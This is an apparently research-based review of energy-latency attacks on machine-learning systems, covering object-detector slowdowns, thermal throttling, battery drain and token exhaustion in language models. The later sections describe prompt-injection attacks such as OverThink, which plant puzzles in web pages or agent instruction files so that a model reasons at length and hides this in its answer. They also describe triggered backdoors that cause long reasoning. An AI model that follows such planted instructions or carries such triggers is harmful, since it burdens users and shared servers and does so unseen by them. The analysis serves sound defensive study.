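*TrackFlood* (2026) describes an attack on some newer object detectors that don't need a step to remove duplicate boxes. The attack makes the detector report many false objects, which the tracker behind it then has to follow. The detector takes no longer than before, but the total time rises. With changes of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, the total rose to between 1.09 and 1.47 times the ordinary figure with one popular tracker, and every frame still met its 33-millisecond deadline. A stress test with changes up to four times as large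 raised the total by as much as 13.5 times, and every frame was late.

### Groundswell and the 30-millisecond budget

*Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi, 2026) provides enough measurements to check this arithmetic on a real detector. Its attack, Groundswell, adds one fixed pattern to every image so that the detector proposes thousands of false boxes. The pattern can leave a band across the middle of the image unaltered, because most cars and pedestrians appear there. A wider band hides the attack better but leaves less room for false boxes.

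These are the results for YOLOv5s, a small detector, on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics processor:

| Setting | Boxes entering the duplicate filter | Filter time | Total time | Original objects still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 101 | 1.7 ms | 15.2 ms | 100% |
| Aggressive | 19,000 | 30.7 ms | 41.4 ms | 18% |
| Intermediate | 17,300 | 23.8 ms | 38.4 ms | 38% |
| Stealthy | 13,000 | 11.6 ms | 24.0 ms | 64% |

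Xia and colleagues assume that a highly automated car needs perception results within 30 milliseconds. The filter normally takes 11% of the total time, so the formula implies that the detector exceeds this limit once the filter becomes about 9.7 times slower. The filter became 18 times slower in the aggressive setting and 6.8 times slower in the stealthy one. The formula predicts total times of 44.2 and 25.1 milliseconds, close to the measured 41.4 and 24.0.

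In the aggressive setting, the number of boxes grew 188-fold, but the total time grew only 2.7-fold. Gu and colleagues point out that the "more than 300-fold" increase in boxes given in the paper's text doesn't match its table. They also write that only the aggressive setting exceeded the 30-millisecond budget, but the intermediate one took 38.4 milliseconds.

Hardware can affect whether an attack pushes a detector past its 30-millisecond budget. On an RTX 3080, the stealthy attack increased the total time from 10.5 to 29.3 milliseconds, a factor of 2.79, which was just within the budget. On an RTX 3090, the aggressive attack slowed the detector by a slightly smaller factor, 2.72, but exceeded the budget. The choice of detector also matters. Two newer versions, YOLOv8s and YOLOv11s, took only 18.2 and 20.9 milliseconds under the aggressive attack. Xia and colleagues do not report how often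 frames exceeded the budget, but with a typical time of 29.3 milliseconds, some may well have.

These results don't prove that Groundswell could disable a car. The 30-millisecond budget comes from a 2023 article in GSA Forum, which Xia and colleagues cite for the two highest levels of driving automation. The engineering body SAE defines these levels, and Gu and colleagues object that they don't set a universal deadline for perception. How long a car can wait depends on its speed, sensors, braking distance and planning software.

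The evaluation was also entirely digital. Xia and colleagues suggest putting the pattern on a sticker over the camera lens or projecting it onto a surface ahead of the car, but they did neither, and they state in their appendix that they did not optimise the patterns for physical use. Even in these digital tests, darkening the images by a fifth of the full brightness range cut the number of boxes from about 15,500 to 6,100. Training the pattern on images of varying brightness raised the number for darkened images to about 9,600.

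The aggressive attack is also not purely an attack on availability. It causes the car to miss four out of five objects, which is a more urgent problem than the extra 26 milliseconds of delay.

### Caps, backlogs, shared servers and fallbacks

The other four conditions in Gu and colleagues' list concern the system around the slow stage.

Caps and timeouts can turn a delay into another kind of failure. If a program abandons any image that takes longer than 50 milliseconds, every result arrives within that limit, but some images produce no result at all. With common protective measures in the AESOP experiments, the operator had to either accept a collapse in throughput or discard 96.7% of the data. Gu and colleagues describe this as a shift from an availability failure to one of utility or integrity. That seems right for an answer cut off halfway, but when the system drops or refuses a request,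 the user still has no access, which is a loss of availability under the statutory definition.

Delays can also accumulate. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second delivers one every 33.3 milliseconds. A detector that needs 41.4 milliseconds for each picture falls 8.1 milliseconds further behind each time. If it processes every picture in order, it is 2.4 seconds behind after ten seconds. If it skips pictures, it stays roughly up to date but processes only 24 a second. Papers on these attacks therefore often report frame rates. In *Can't Slow Me Down*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to resist such an attack and raised its speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames a second on a small computer made for robots and vehicles. At 13 frames a second, the undefended detector would miss more than half the pictures from a camera that takes 30 a second.

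Trackers accumulate work in another way, because they keep objects in memory when those objects briefly disappear. A false object in one frame can slow the processing of many later ones. In a later test of the SlowTrack attack, the average number of objects in the tracker's memory rose from 20.5 to about 1,678. Tracking time rose from 3.3 to 140 milliseconds, a factor of 43, which is roughly a tenth of the factor first reported for the same attack. When work builds up this way, the system's recovery time after an attack matters more than the delay to any one frame.

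When an attack slows a shared server, most of the victims may be people who never sent an unusual request. The busier the server already was, the more they suffer. In the textbook queueing model of a single server with random arrivals and random job lengths, the average response time is 1 ÷ (capacity − demand). Suppose the server can handle 100 requests a second and an attack multiplies demand by 2.16. If ordinary demand is 10 requests a second, the average response time rises from 11 to 13 milliseconds, which nobody will notice, but if ordinary demand is 45, it rises from 18 to 357 milliseconds.

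The figure of 2.16 comes from GateDrain, an attack on systems in which a small model on a device passes difficult inputs to a larger one in the cloud. Near full capacity, the attack raised the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary users by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how their requests arrived. For language models, the strain on shared resources can matter more than the length of any single answer. Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which directly overloading the server's scheduler and memory did more damage than making the model write longer answers.

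The last condition is the fallback policy, which determines what the system does when a result is late. In a driving simulator, SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car programmed to stop safely whenever its perception falls behind might have avoided the crashes, but its passengers would be stranded at the roadside. Availability is lost in both cases, but the fallback affects how much harm follows, which NIST's impact levels measure.

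### Do detector attacks work in practice?

Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) doubt that attacks on the duplicate filter have much practical effect, and conclude in *Latency NMS Attacks* that the attacks in their current form are "just fantasy". *Overload* (2023), which introduced one of these attacks, concedes that its setting may seem impractical and treats the question of practicality as outside its scope.

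Monteuuis and colleagues built an evaluation framework, EVADE, and applied it to the four attacks of this kind whose code was public: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges. They used 15 YOLO models, seven hardware platforms, three image collections, three software formats and three defences. They also tested models compressed to 8-bit numbers. They generated 114 sets of attacked images.

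The attacks generally did not transfer. An image designed to slow down one version or size of YOLO had little effect on another, so the attacker has to know exactly which model is running. The fixed patterns of Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges did not work on a different image collection, even when both collections showed road scenes. All four attacks still worked after a change of software format, and Overload also worked after compression to 8-bit numbers.

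The transfer results matter more when the model is harder to identify. Xia and colleagues point out that some driving software uses publicly documented detectors, and an attacker can download the same ones. The failure to transfer protects an operator who has trained a private model much better than one who uses a standard model unchanged.

Monteuuis and colleagues compared the attacks' timing with limits of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They concluded that no attack can produce enough boxes to exceed those limits when the filter runs on a graphics processor. The filter is slower on an ordinary processor, and the outcome there depends on how many boxes the model can pass to it. YOLOv5 passes at most 25,000, so an attack could reach two seconds. YOLOv8 passes at most 8,000, which would keep an attack under 500 milliseconds.

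Gu and colleagues think the study by Monteuuis and colleagues is strong evidence against the practical importance of these attacks, but they have several reservations. Monteuuis and colleagues measured how long the filter takes for different numbers of artificial boxes and used those measurements to calculate attack times, instead of timing every attack on every platform. Their main measure of success was the number of boxes left after filtering, although the filter's workload depends on how many boxes enter it. They also tested only one family of detectors.

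They also left out DetStorm, a projector-based physical attack by Muller, Song and colleagues (2025), because its code was not public. They argue that it shares the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but did not measure this. (Monteuuis and Petit also co-wrote the DetStorm paper.) DetStorm's published results include delays of up to 8.1 seconds, but when Xia and colleagues ran their own digital version on YOLOv5s, the total time was 41.1 milliseconds. This gap supports Gu and colleagues' view that an amplification factor is specific to a particular combination of attack, model and settings. The original studies often did not report the settings that matter most, such as the image resolution and the limit on boxes.

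The disagreement between "threat" and "fantasy" is partly about the deadline. Groundswell's 41.4 milliseconds would exceed the 30-millisecond budget that Xia and colleagues use and the 33 milliseconds in *TrackFlood*. It would meet the 50 milliseconds that another tracking study uses and fall far below the 100 to 500 milliseconds in EVADE. These budgets don't all cover the same stages, but even if the measurement is correct, the verdict depends on which budget is used.

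Some attacks slow a system so much that the choice of budget does not matter. In *CP-FREEZER*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) attacked cars that share sensor data by radio. On a real vehicle testbed, they made the combined perception system over 90 times slower, so each frame took more than three seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels about 42 metres in three seconds. EVADE does not apply to this result, because the attack goes through messages between vehicles and not through the camera's duplicate filter.

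### Who sets the deadline when there is no specification?

Shirey's definition does not help when a system has no performance specifications. Someone still has to choose a deadline, and in the studies above the researchers chose it. Whoever chooses it can make the same attack look more or less serious by shortening or lengthening the deadline.

The deadline for a physical task can often be calculated. Suppose a car has to stop within 20 metres of where an obstacle first becomes visible, and its brakes slow it by 7 metres per second every second. At 30 km/h it needs 5 metres to brake, which leaves 15 metres, or 1.8 seconds, to react. At 50 km/h it has 0.45 seconds. At 60 km/h it has about 10 milliseconds, and the YOLOv5s detector would be too slow even without an attack. These times have to cover the camera, the planning software and the brakes' response as well as the model. A single time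 budget for "autonomous driving" therefore makes little sense, because the same car needs a different one at each speed.

Unlike a car that must brake in time, a chatbot has no physical deadline for responding. Gu and colleagues call an assistant that takes thirty seconds to begin responding "unusable", which is reasonable for a conversation but not for a report that someone needs by tomorrow morning. One alternative is to count a service as unavailable when it becomes much slower than its users expect from its usual speed. This reflects what people rely on, but a service that had always been too slow would never count as unavailable, while one that improved from ten seconds to one could become unavailable by going back to ten.

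The statutory wording supports judging timeliness by the user's purpose rather than by the operator's promises or past performance, because it concerns the use of information. Whoever deploys the model is usually best placed to find out what that purpose requires, and should write down a deadline for each use before anything goes wrong. If they haven't, an investigator can still report the miss rate at several plausible deadlines. A service that failed at all of them was unavailable on any reasonable reading. If it failed only at the shortest, whether it was unavailable depends on which users needed answers that quickly.

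## Do overheating, shutdown and battery drain count?

Overheating and battery drain make a model unavailable once the device becomes too slow to be useful or switches off. Before that point, the user still gets the answer on time, and the attack has only wasted energy.

### From extra computation to a slower chip

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. An attack on a model can therefore affect the hardware in four steps:

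1. The chip does more work, which raises its average power, the energy it uses per second.
2. The chip warms up until it loses heat as fast as it produces it.
3. If the temperature reaches a set limit, the device lowers the chip's clock speed, and usually its voltage too. This is thermal throttling. The chip produces less heat but also does fewer operations per second.
4. If the temperature still rises to a second, higher limit, the device switches off to prevent damage. This is thermal shutdown.

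The first step doesn't always happen, because energy and power are different things. Shumailov and colleagues write the energy a chip uses as

energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time.

A chip uses static power just by being on, while its dynamic power depends on how much of its circuitry is active. Sponge examples increase this activity, the time each job takes, or both. More activity heats the chip directly, but longer jobs raise its average power only if it would otherwise have been idle. A chip that was already constantly busy therefore gets no hotter when each job takes longer.

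As an illustration with assumed numbers, suppose a camera delivers a picture every 30 milliseconds. The chip uses 9 watts when busy and 1.5 watts when idle, and an ordinary picture keeps it busy for 10 milliseconds. Its average power is (10 × 9 + 20 × 1.5) ÷ 30, or 4 watts. If an attack doubles the processing time to 20 milliseconds, the average rises to 6.5 watts. The temperature at which the chip settles is

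final temperature = air temperature + thermal resistance × power,

where thermal resistance is the number of degrees the chip warms up for each watt. With air at 25 °C and a resistance of 10 °C per watt, the chip settles at 65 °C on ordinary pictures. On attacked pictures it would settle at 90 °C, which is above a throttling limit of 85 °C.

The attack delays each answer by 10 milliseconds, but the chip still finishes before the next picture arrives. Once throttling starts, whether the chip keeps up depends on how much the clock slows down. An attacked picture takes 27 milliseconds if the clock loses a quarter of its speed, which is still fast enough, but 40 milliseconds if it loses half, and the chip then falls behind.

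Chips also take time to heat up. In the simplest model, the temperature after *t* seconds is

*T*(*t*) = *T*_final − (*T*_final − *T*_start) × e^(−*t*/τ),

where the time constant τ describes how slowly the chip responds. Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, assumed 30 seconds for a robot's processor. With that value, the chip in the illustration needs about 48 seconds to go from 65 to 85 °C, which means 1,600 attacked pictures in a row. A single one raises the temperature by about 0.025 °C. The attacker also has to supply more than 80% of the pictures, because the chip reaches 85 °C only if its average power is at least 6 watts. One expensive input is therefore rarely enough, unless it keeps the chip busy for a minute or more, as a request to a language model might.

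### Heat as a cause of unavailability

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's report on attacks against AI systems (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes higher hardware temperature in its glossary entry for energy-latency attacks, along with cancelled hardware optimisations, longer computing time and massively increased energy use. The report's index lists these attacks under availability violations, which might suggest that heating a chip is enough to count as one.

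The glossary's entry for energy-latency attacks makes more sense as a description of typical effects than as a strict test. It closely follows a sentence in which Shumailov and colleagues summarise what their own attacks could do. It also joins the four effects with "and", so a strict test would exclude an attack that used extra energy without causing any delay. The same glossary defines the violation itself, an availability breakdown, as a disruption of other users' or processes' timely and reliable access to a system's outputs or functionality. A chip that runs hot while the system still responds on time does not meet that definition.

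Heat and slowdown can also occur separately. When Roy and colleagues ran a large object detector nonstop for seven minutes on a laptop with an Apple M5 chip, the temperature approached a fitted final value of 95.6 °C. The detector did not slow down, taking 187 milliseconds per picture in the first 30 seconds and 186 in the last 30. *MATTER* (2024) describes an attack that sends false temperature readings to a phone chip's thermal management. The attack cut performance by up to 73% without having to heat the chip, and it needs no input to a model.

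Heat may still cause a device to fail later. Shumailov and colleagues cite an estimate that a 15 °C rise doubles the failure rate of components. A device that is more likely to break next year is less reliable in the engineering sense, but its users haven't lost access yet.

### Throttling and missed deadlines

Neural networks can make a device throttle without any attacker. In *Impact of Thermal Throttling on Long-Term Visual Inference* (2020), Benoit-Cattin, Velasco-Montero and Fernández-Berni ran image models on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, and found that throttling could begin within seconds. A fan prevented it in every indoor test and raised throughput by up to about 90%.

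Language models have the same problem on small devices. In *ThermE* (2026), the built-in protection of an edge chip, a processor for use outside data centres, activated only after most of the thermal margin was gone. It then lowered the clock speed in stages, so the model took longer to start answering and to produce each further token.

Whether throttling makes the system unavailable depends on the deadline. Roy and colleagues simulated a robot on two-minute missions in hot air. The simulated chip throttles to 60% power at 90 °C and returns to full speed when it cools to 85 °C. When the robot always used its largest detector, it went as long as 12.5 seconds without an on-time result in air at 45 °C, and as long as 91 seconds at 55 °C.

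The formulas above show why ten degrees made such a difference. The large detector uses 25 watts, or 15 when throttled, and the assumed thermal resistance is 2 °C per watt. In air at 45 °C, a throttled chip cools towards 75 °C, so it drops from 90 °C to 85 °C, where throttling ends, in about 12 seconds. In air at 55 °C, it cools towards 85 °C ever more slowly without reaching it, so it stays throttled for the rest of the mission.

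In those tests the deadline was the large detector's median processing time, so it missed about half its deadlines even on a cool chip. Roy and colleagues then allowed 25% more time and let the robot switch to a smaller detector after a slow result. The chip was still throttling for 12% of the mission at 45 °C and 36% at 55 °C, but the robot missed only 0.5% and 1.0% of its deadlines. It paid for this with less accurate detections. Throttling on its own is therefore not an availability violation, but the missed deadlines it causes are. (The throttling in this study is simulated. The M5 laptop, whose measured heating fitted the model well, never throttled.)

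### Has an attack ever caused throttling or shutdown?

Shumailov and colleagues report that on several occasions they pushed a graphics processor past its throttling point and sometimes crashed its drivers, the software through which programs use the chip. They give no temperatures or slowdowns for these incidents, and they place deliberate throttling and heating beyond the scope of their paper. A driver crash is an availability violation because it ends access until the driver restarts. The report is too brief to show how often either event happened or whether heat caused the crashes.

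The claim has become stronger as it has been repeated. According to Schneier on Security's *Attacking the Performance of Machine Learning Systems*, some hardware "would shut down due to overheating". A driver crash differs from a thermal shutdown, in which a device switches off to protect itself. None of these studies documents a thermal shutdown caused by an attack on a model, with a measured temperature and a comparison run without the attack.

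Such an attack is physically possible, but it would have to get past throttling, which is meant to stop the temperature from rising further. It would be most likely to succeed where cooling is poor or the air is already hot. Roy and colleagues cite a test of an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots, in an outdoor enclosure set to 40 °C. The computer throttled under an artificial stress test but not while running an object detector, which used about half as much power.

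A thermal shutdown would clearly violate availability, because it ends both access and use. It would also stop every other program on the device.

### Sponge poisoning on phones

*Energy-Latency Attacks to On-Device Neural Networks via Sponge Poisoning* comes closest to a physical test of heat and battery drain. The researchers trained two small image classifiers, MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, to produce fewer zero activations. They then ran them continuously on two phone chips, the Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, which was recent at the time, and the Snapdragon 845, which has an older and weaker accelerator. They used flight mode, closed all other programs and dimmed the screen as far as possible.

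The table shows how much of the battery each test used and how the poisoned model's running time compared with the clean model's after the first ten passes through the test images. The ranges cover three strengths of attack on MobileNetV3.

| Chip and model | Battery used, clean | Battery used, poisoned | Change in running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV3 | 16% | 17–21% | 9–13% shorter |
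| Snapdragon 8 Gen 1, MobileNetV2 | 16% | 20% | 0.4% longer |
| Snapdragon 845, MobileNetV3 | 16% | 18–19% | 0.3–2% shorter |
| Snapdragon 845, MobileNetV2 | 14% | 16% | 4% longer |

On the newer chip, a full battery would last for about six runs of the clean MobileNetV3 but fewer than five of the most strongly poisoned version. The paper draws no firm conclusion about the older chip, and poisoning does not consistently slow the model on either.

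Even the battery result is uncertain. The tests also logged the current leaving the battery. Multiplying the average current by the running time gives about 1,043 milliampere-hours for the clean MobileNetV3 on the newer chip and 1,081 for the most strongly poisoned one, an increase of less than 4%. But the drain shown on the battery indicator, which displays only whole percentages, rose by 31%. For MobileNetV2, the calculated increase is about 1%, against 25% on the indicator. The paper notes that Android's restrictions make accurate energy measurements difficult.

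The phone with the newer chip throttled with both the clean and poisoned models. Average power with the clean MobileNetV3 fell from 9.3 watts in the first ten passes to 6.3 watts afterwards, and each pass took about 27% longer. The most strongly poisoned version slowed down by only about 15%. The paper calls throttling inevitable in its set-up, so the early passes were recorded separately. Its introduction warns that overheating could shut down a whole system, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate this.

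### When a drained battery counts

Attacks on batteries are older than attacks on neural networks. In *The Resurrecting Duckling* (1999), Stajano and Anderson described a "sleep deprivation" attack on wireless devices that save power by sleeping most of the time. The attacker keeps sending requests that look legitimate, so the device stays awake until its battery is flat. The attacker can then leave, and the device stays unavailable until somebody recharges or replaces the battery. Anderson later co-wrote the sponge-example paper.

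An attack on a model can drain the battery by making each answer use more energy, even if the device sleeps as often as before. The device loses availability when it switches off before its owner would normally have recharged it. The charge normally left at recharging time is the battery's equivalent of slack. Suppose an attack raises a phone's total energy use by a quarter. If the phone normally uses 60% of its battery in a 16-hour day, it now uses 75% and still lasts the day. If it normally uses 90%, it goes flat after about 14 hours, and the owner has no phone for about the last two hours of the day.

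Gu and colleagues give the example of a sensor that runs out of battery before its mission ends because its model suddenly uses ten times its energy budget. The published measurements show much smaller effects. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues write that research has shown that attacks that raise a model's energy use can drain a phone's battery, but one of the two studies they cite, by Cinà and colleagues, took all its energy figures from a simulator.

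Raptis and Stratigopoulos estimate that their fixed pattern would make a gesture-recognition device use about 70 more joules a day at one gesture per second. Over a year that adds up to 7 watt-hours, roughly two-fifths of one full charge of the newer phone in the sponge-poisoning test. The extra drain could matter more for a small sensor, but the attack raises the network's energy use by only 9%. A sensor battery that normally lasts 100 days would last about 92 if the network used all of the sensor's energy, and about 98 if it used a fifth.

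The same attack also lowered accuracy by 5.6 to 10.4 percentage points across the three networks, so its victims might notice wrong answers long before the battery drain.

### Power and cooling in data centres

Data centres often have more servers than their power supply could support if all of them ran at full power, because servers rarely peak together. Suppose 100 servers can use up to 1 kilowatt each but normally use 0.6, for a total of 60 kilowatts, and the supply can deliver 80 kilowatts. If an attack raised every server to 0.9 kilowatts, they would need 90, and the operator would have to slow some of them down or risk an overload. Cooling systems could face a similar problem if operators size them for typical heat output.

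Shumailov and colleagues cite earlier research on power attacks, in which malicious users make power use spike on many machines at once. They suggest that sponge examples could have a similar effect, but they did not test this. An attacker would have to reach many servers on the same power supply at once, and servers that were already busy might not use much more power. If the attack succeeded, slower servers would violate availability only for customers whose answers came too late, while a tripped circuit breaker would cut off everyone on that supply, including customers who don't use a model.

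## Does exhausting tokens, memory or money count?

An attack that uses up a language model's tokens or memory violates availability if somebody's answer comes too late or never arrives. If every answer still arrives on time and only the bill grows, the attack falls outside the definition NIST (2025) uses for AI systems, although other security catalogues list the extra cost as a threat in its own right. Which of these happens depends on the length of the model's output, how the server shares its capacity among users, and who pays.

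### Why output length sets the cost

A language model reads its input in one burst of parallel computation but writes its output one token at a time. After each token it calculates a probability for every token that could come next, including an end signal. Generation stops when the end signal comes up or when the output reaches the operator's limit. The user's wait is roughly

time to the first token + (number of output tokens − 1) × time per further token.

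Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, timed a model with 8 billion parameters. Without an attack, it took 0.15 seconds to produce the first token and about 35 milliseconds for each further one. At that speed, an answer of 100 tokens takes less than 4 seconds and one of 10,000 tokens takes almost 6 minutes.

Gu and colleagues point out that the attacker gains mainly by increasing the number of steps, not by making each step use much more resources. A small change in the probability of the end signal can greatly change that number. If the chance of stopping were the same after every token, the average length would be 1 divided by that chance, so a chance of 0.5% would give an average of 200 tokens and 0.02% would give 5,000. In real models the chance varies from token to token, but an attacker who can keep it low throughout gets a very long answer.

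Reasoning models give attackers more opportunity to drive up token use, because they write out intermediate steps before the answer and usually write more of them for harder problems. Providers often hide these reasoning tokens, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost without users noticing.

### Delaying the end signal

The first attacks of this kind targeted translation. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that TranSlowDown and NMTSloth delayed the end signal by making tiny changes to a sentence, which could push the translation towards its maximum length. Engorgio, a later attack on general language models, searches for a prompt that lowers the end signal's score throughout the output.

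Other attacks are designed to make the model repeat itself in a loop. One uses a prompt trained to make the model repeat a greeting 24 times, and another, LoopLLM, searches for inputs that cause repetitive output. Once a model starts repeating itself, the probability that it will produce the same text again rises quickly, so the loop tends to continue. Zhang and colleagues call this "unbounded drift". They distinguish it from overthinking, in which the output still concerns the task and would end normally, but is much longer than necessary.

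Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, argue that attacks aimed at a long stretch of output are unstable. Models usually choose each token partly at random, and one unexpected token can take the text off the planned course. Their own attack aims only at a short opening phrase that expresses doubt. It adds a prefix to the user's question and adjusts it to minimise

αL₁ + βL₂ + λL₃,

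where α, β and λ set the weight of each term. L₁ is low when the model is likely to open with the doubtful phrase. L₂ is low when the tokens after words such as "wait" still draw heavily on that phrase, even late in the answer. L₃ is low when the model is uncertain about its next token, because a model that grows confident tends to finish.

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to the prefix help, while an attacker without one uses the results of earlier queries to choose the next prefix. Miao and colleagues compared both versions of the attack with more than ten others on five collections of problems. The largest increases in length were 31.5 times with a copy, on a set of school mathematics problems, and 18.5 times without one. These are maximums, so an operator can't use them to estimate what a typical attack would cost.

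A theorem in the same paper links the three terms to a lower bound on the expected length. But it assumes that L₂ and L₃ cap the probability of the end signal, which is most of what one would want to prove. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

### Making a model reason for too long

*OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker hides an unrelated puzzle in a web page, document or code repository that the model will read while answering a user's question. The attacker doesn't change the question itself. The model solves the puzzle in its hidden reasoning, then answers the question, usually as well as it would have without the puzzle.

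Puzzles that people find easier can use more tokens than harder ones. Averaged over three models, a Sudoku took about 21,000 reasoning tokens and a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad about 8,900. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models spend longest on problems with many small steps they can check, because they may try again after each check. For most tests, the researchers used Markov decision processes, planning exercises in which the solver repeatedly updates the value of several situations.

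They then searched for versions of a puzzle that make the model use more reasoning tokens. A language model wrote new variants based on a few that had already scored well, and the score was the average logarithm of the token count. Using logarithms reduced the effect of chance, since the same puzzle can take very different numbers of tokens on different runs. The attacker also has to give the model a plausible reason to solve the puzzle without mentioning it in the answer.

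The often-quoted figure of 46 times comes from OpenAI's o1 on SQuAD, a set of questions about short Wikipedia passages. The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens for o1 on all the question sets, using one general-purpose version of the attack:

| Questions | No attack | Attack | Increase | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times | 7,280 |
| FreshQA, on current facts | 570 | 7,150 | 13 times | 6,580 |
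| Object placement | 720 | 7,320 | 10 times | 6,600 |
| Team allocation | 1,180 | 7,540 | 6 times | 6,360 |
| Murder mysteries | 1,300 | 7,710 | 6 times | 6,410 |

The hidden puzzle adds about 6,400 to 7,300 tokens whatever the user asks. The factor reaches 46 on SQuAD largely because those questions normally need little reasoning. The number of extra tokens is more useful than the factor for estimating a delay or a bill.

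On SQuAD, the increases for the nine models tested ranged from 13 to 46 times. Accuracy mostly held up there, but on harder questions it rose in some cases and fell in others. Claude 3.7 solved 80% of the murder mysteries without the attack and 66% with it, while Gemini 2.5 went from 58% to 66%. Each of these tests had only 50 mysteries, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Tailoring the puzzle to the document raised DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on FreshQA by 23.3 times, but it also made the attack easier to notice, because accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and traces of the puzzle appeared in some answers.

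Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, were vulnerable to different degrees. When the puzzle was in a file of instructions for the agent, average reasoning tokens rose 2.8 times for Claude Code, 4.3 times for Codex and 12.7 times for OpenCode. The paper's abstract reports increases of up to 17 times for coding agents, but no average in its results is that high. All the finished programs still passed their tests. The agents also wrote extra files to solve the puzzle. Claude Code's output tokens rose more than its reasoning tokens, from about 2,500 to 10,500, so counting only reasoning tokens would understate the increase.

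*Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead damages the problem itself. The method splits a problem into its premises and final question, then swaps questions between problems, exchanges premises, deletes some or adds irrelevant ones. A genetic search keeps the versions that produce the longest reasoning and the most hesitation words. The paper tested DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Thinking, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared the results with the original problems and with problems from which people had removed a premise. The largest increase was 26.1 times, on the MATH collection. Inputs developed on a small open model also worked on large commercial ones.

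These two attacks have different victims. OverThink makes an innocent user wait longer for the answer to a sensible question. With a deliberately broken problem, the user is usually the attacker, who doesn't need the answer, so the attack harms availability only if it slows the server for other people.

*CODE* (2026) describes an attack on systems that look up documents before answering. The attacker plants contradictions in the document collection, which make the model reason for longer. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's question or the model's internals.

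### Poisoned training and injected tasks

An attacker can also train a model to write too much. The training data might pair ordinary questions with needlessly long answers, or it might contain a trigger, such as a particular phrase, that causes long reasoning only when the trigger appears in a user's input. Zhang and colleagues list BadReasoner and BadThink as triggered attacks on reasoning models. They also describe BitHydra, which lengthens outputs by flipping bits in the model's stored parameters, so the attacker doesn't need to influence training.

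A trigger makes the attack harder to find, because the model behaves normally in tests that don't contain it. Further training may not remove the hidden behaviour either, which matters for companies that build on somebody else's model. NIST cites research in which similar behaviour survived both fine-tuning by later users and additional safety training, although the research did not specifically concern excessive output.

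The simplest method is to put an instruction in a web page or document telling the model to do something slow before it answers. This requires no training and no search for a special input. NIST lists it under availability attacks as "time-consuming background tasks" (NISTAML.017) and notes that the instruction can be brief, such as a request to repeat some step in a loop. OverThink is a more elaborate form of this technique. Injected instructions can also block a system's functions or spoil its output, but those attacks don't depend on exhausting resources.

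### How one request in a hundred can overload a server

A few long-running requests can delay everyone on a shared server. If the server handles one request at a time, each takes 2 seconds, and 0.4 requests arrive per second, it is busy 80% of the time (0.4 × 2 = 0.8).

Now suppose 1% of the requests take 50 times as long, or 100 seconds each. The average request takes 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 2.98 seconds, and the load becomes 0.4 × 2.98 = 1.19, or 119%. Each second brings in 1.19 seconds of work, so the backlog grows by 0.19 seconds every second for as long as the attack continues. After an hour, a new request waits about eleven and a half minutes, although the attacker has sent only about 14 of that hour's 1,440 requests.

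In general, the queue grows without limit if

*r* × *s* × (1 + *p*(*k* − 1)) > 1,

where *r* is the number of requests per second, *s* is the ordinary time per request, *p* is the share of expensive requests and *k* is how many times more they cost. In the example, about 0.5% of requests would be enough.

Even an attack that stays below this limit can cause long waits. If only one request in 400 takes 100 seconds, the load is about 90% and the queue doesn't grow forever. With random arrivals, the average wait before a request starts is

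*r* × average of (service time)² ÷ (2 × (1 − load)).

Squaring gives the rare long requests a lot of weight. The attack raises the average wait from 4 seconds to 57 seconds, because anyone who arrives behind a 100-second request has to wait for it to finish.

### Do long answers slow down other users?

Language-model servers process several requests together, in a batch. At each step, the accelerator produces one token for each request in the batch. It spends much of that step reading the model's parameters from memory, but it reads them once for the whole batch, so another request adds relatively little time.

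Older systems often kept a batch together until its longest answer was complete, so one long answer could delay all the others. With continuous batching, the scheduler (the program that decides which requests run) starts a waiting request as soon as another finishes. An attacker's endless answer occupies one place in the batch, while short requests continue to run in the others.

Wang, Fan and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that attacks that lengthen a model's output do little harm in production, and that the scheduler is the weak point. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-8B, on one accelerator, with 16 requests in a batch. When 50–75% of the requests were LoopLLM attacks, normal users waited only 3–5.7% longer for the first token, and the time for each later token rose by about 7%.

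They also derived a limit on how much an attacker's request can add to another user's average wait for a first token:

added wait ≤ time to read the attacker's input ÷ number of places in the batch.

If reading the input takes 100 milliseconds and there are 16 places, the added wait is at most about 6 milliseconds, however long the attacker's answer is. But this holds only if the server has enough memory and its load stays below 1 − 1/16, or about 94%.

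Continuous batching therefore lets a server handle more requests before it becomes overloaded, but it can still be overloaded. Suppose each of the 16 places could work as fast as the single server in the queue example. Together they could handle 6.4 ordinary requests a second at 80% load. If 1% of those requests took 50 times as much work, the load would again be 119%.

Memory may run out first. For every token in a conversation, a model stores intermediate results in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. The space for one token is

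2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number.

A model with 36 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and 2 bytes per number needs about 147 kilobytes of cache per token. An accelerator with 27 gigabytes free for the cache can hold about 184,000 tokens, so 18 conversations of 10,000 tokens each nearly fill that space.

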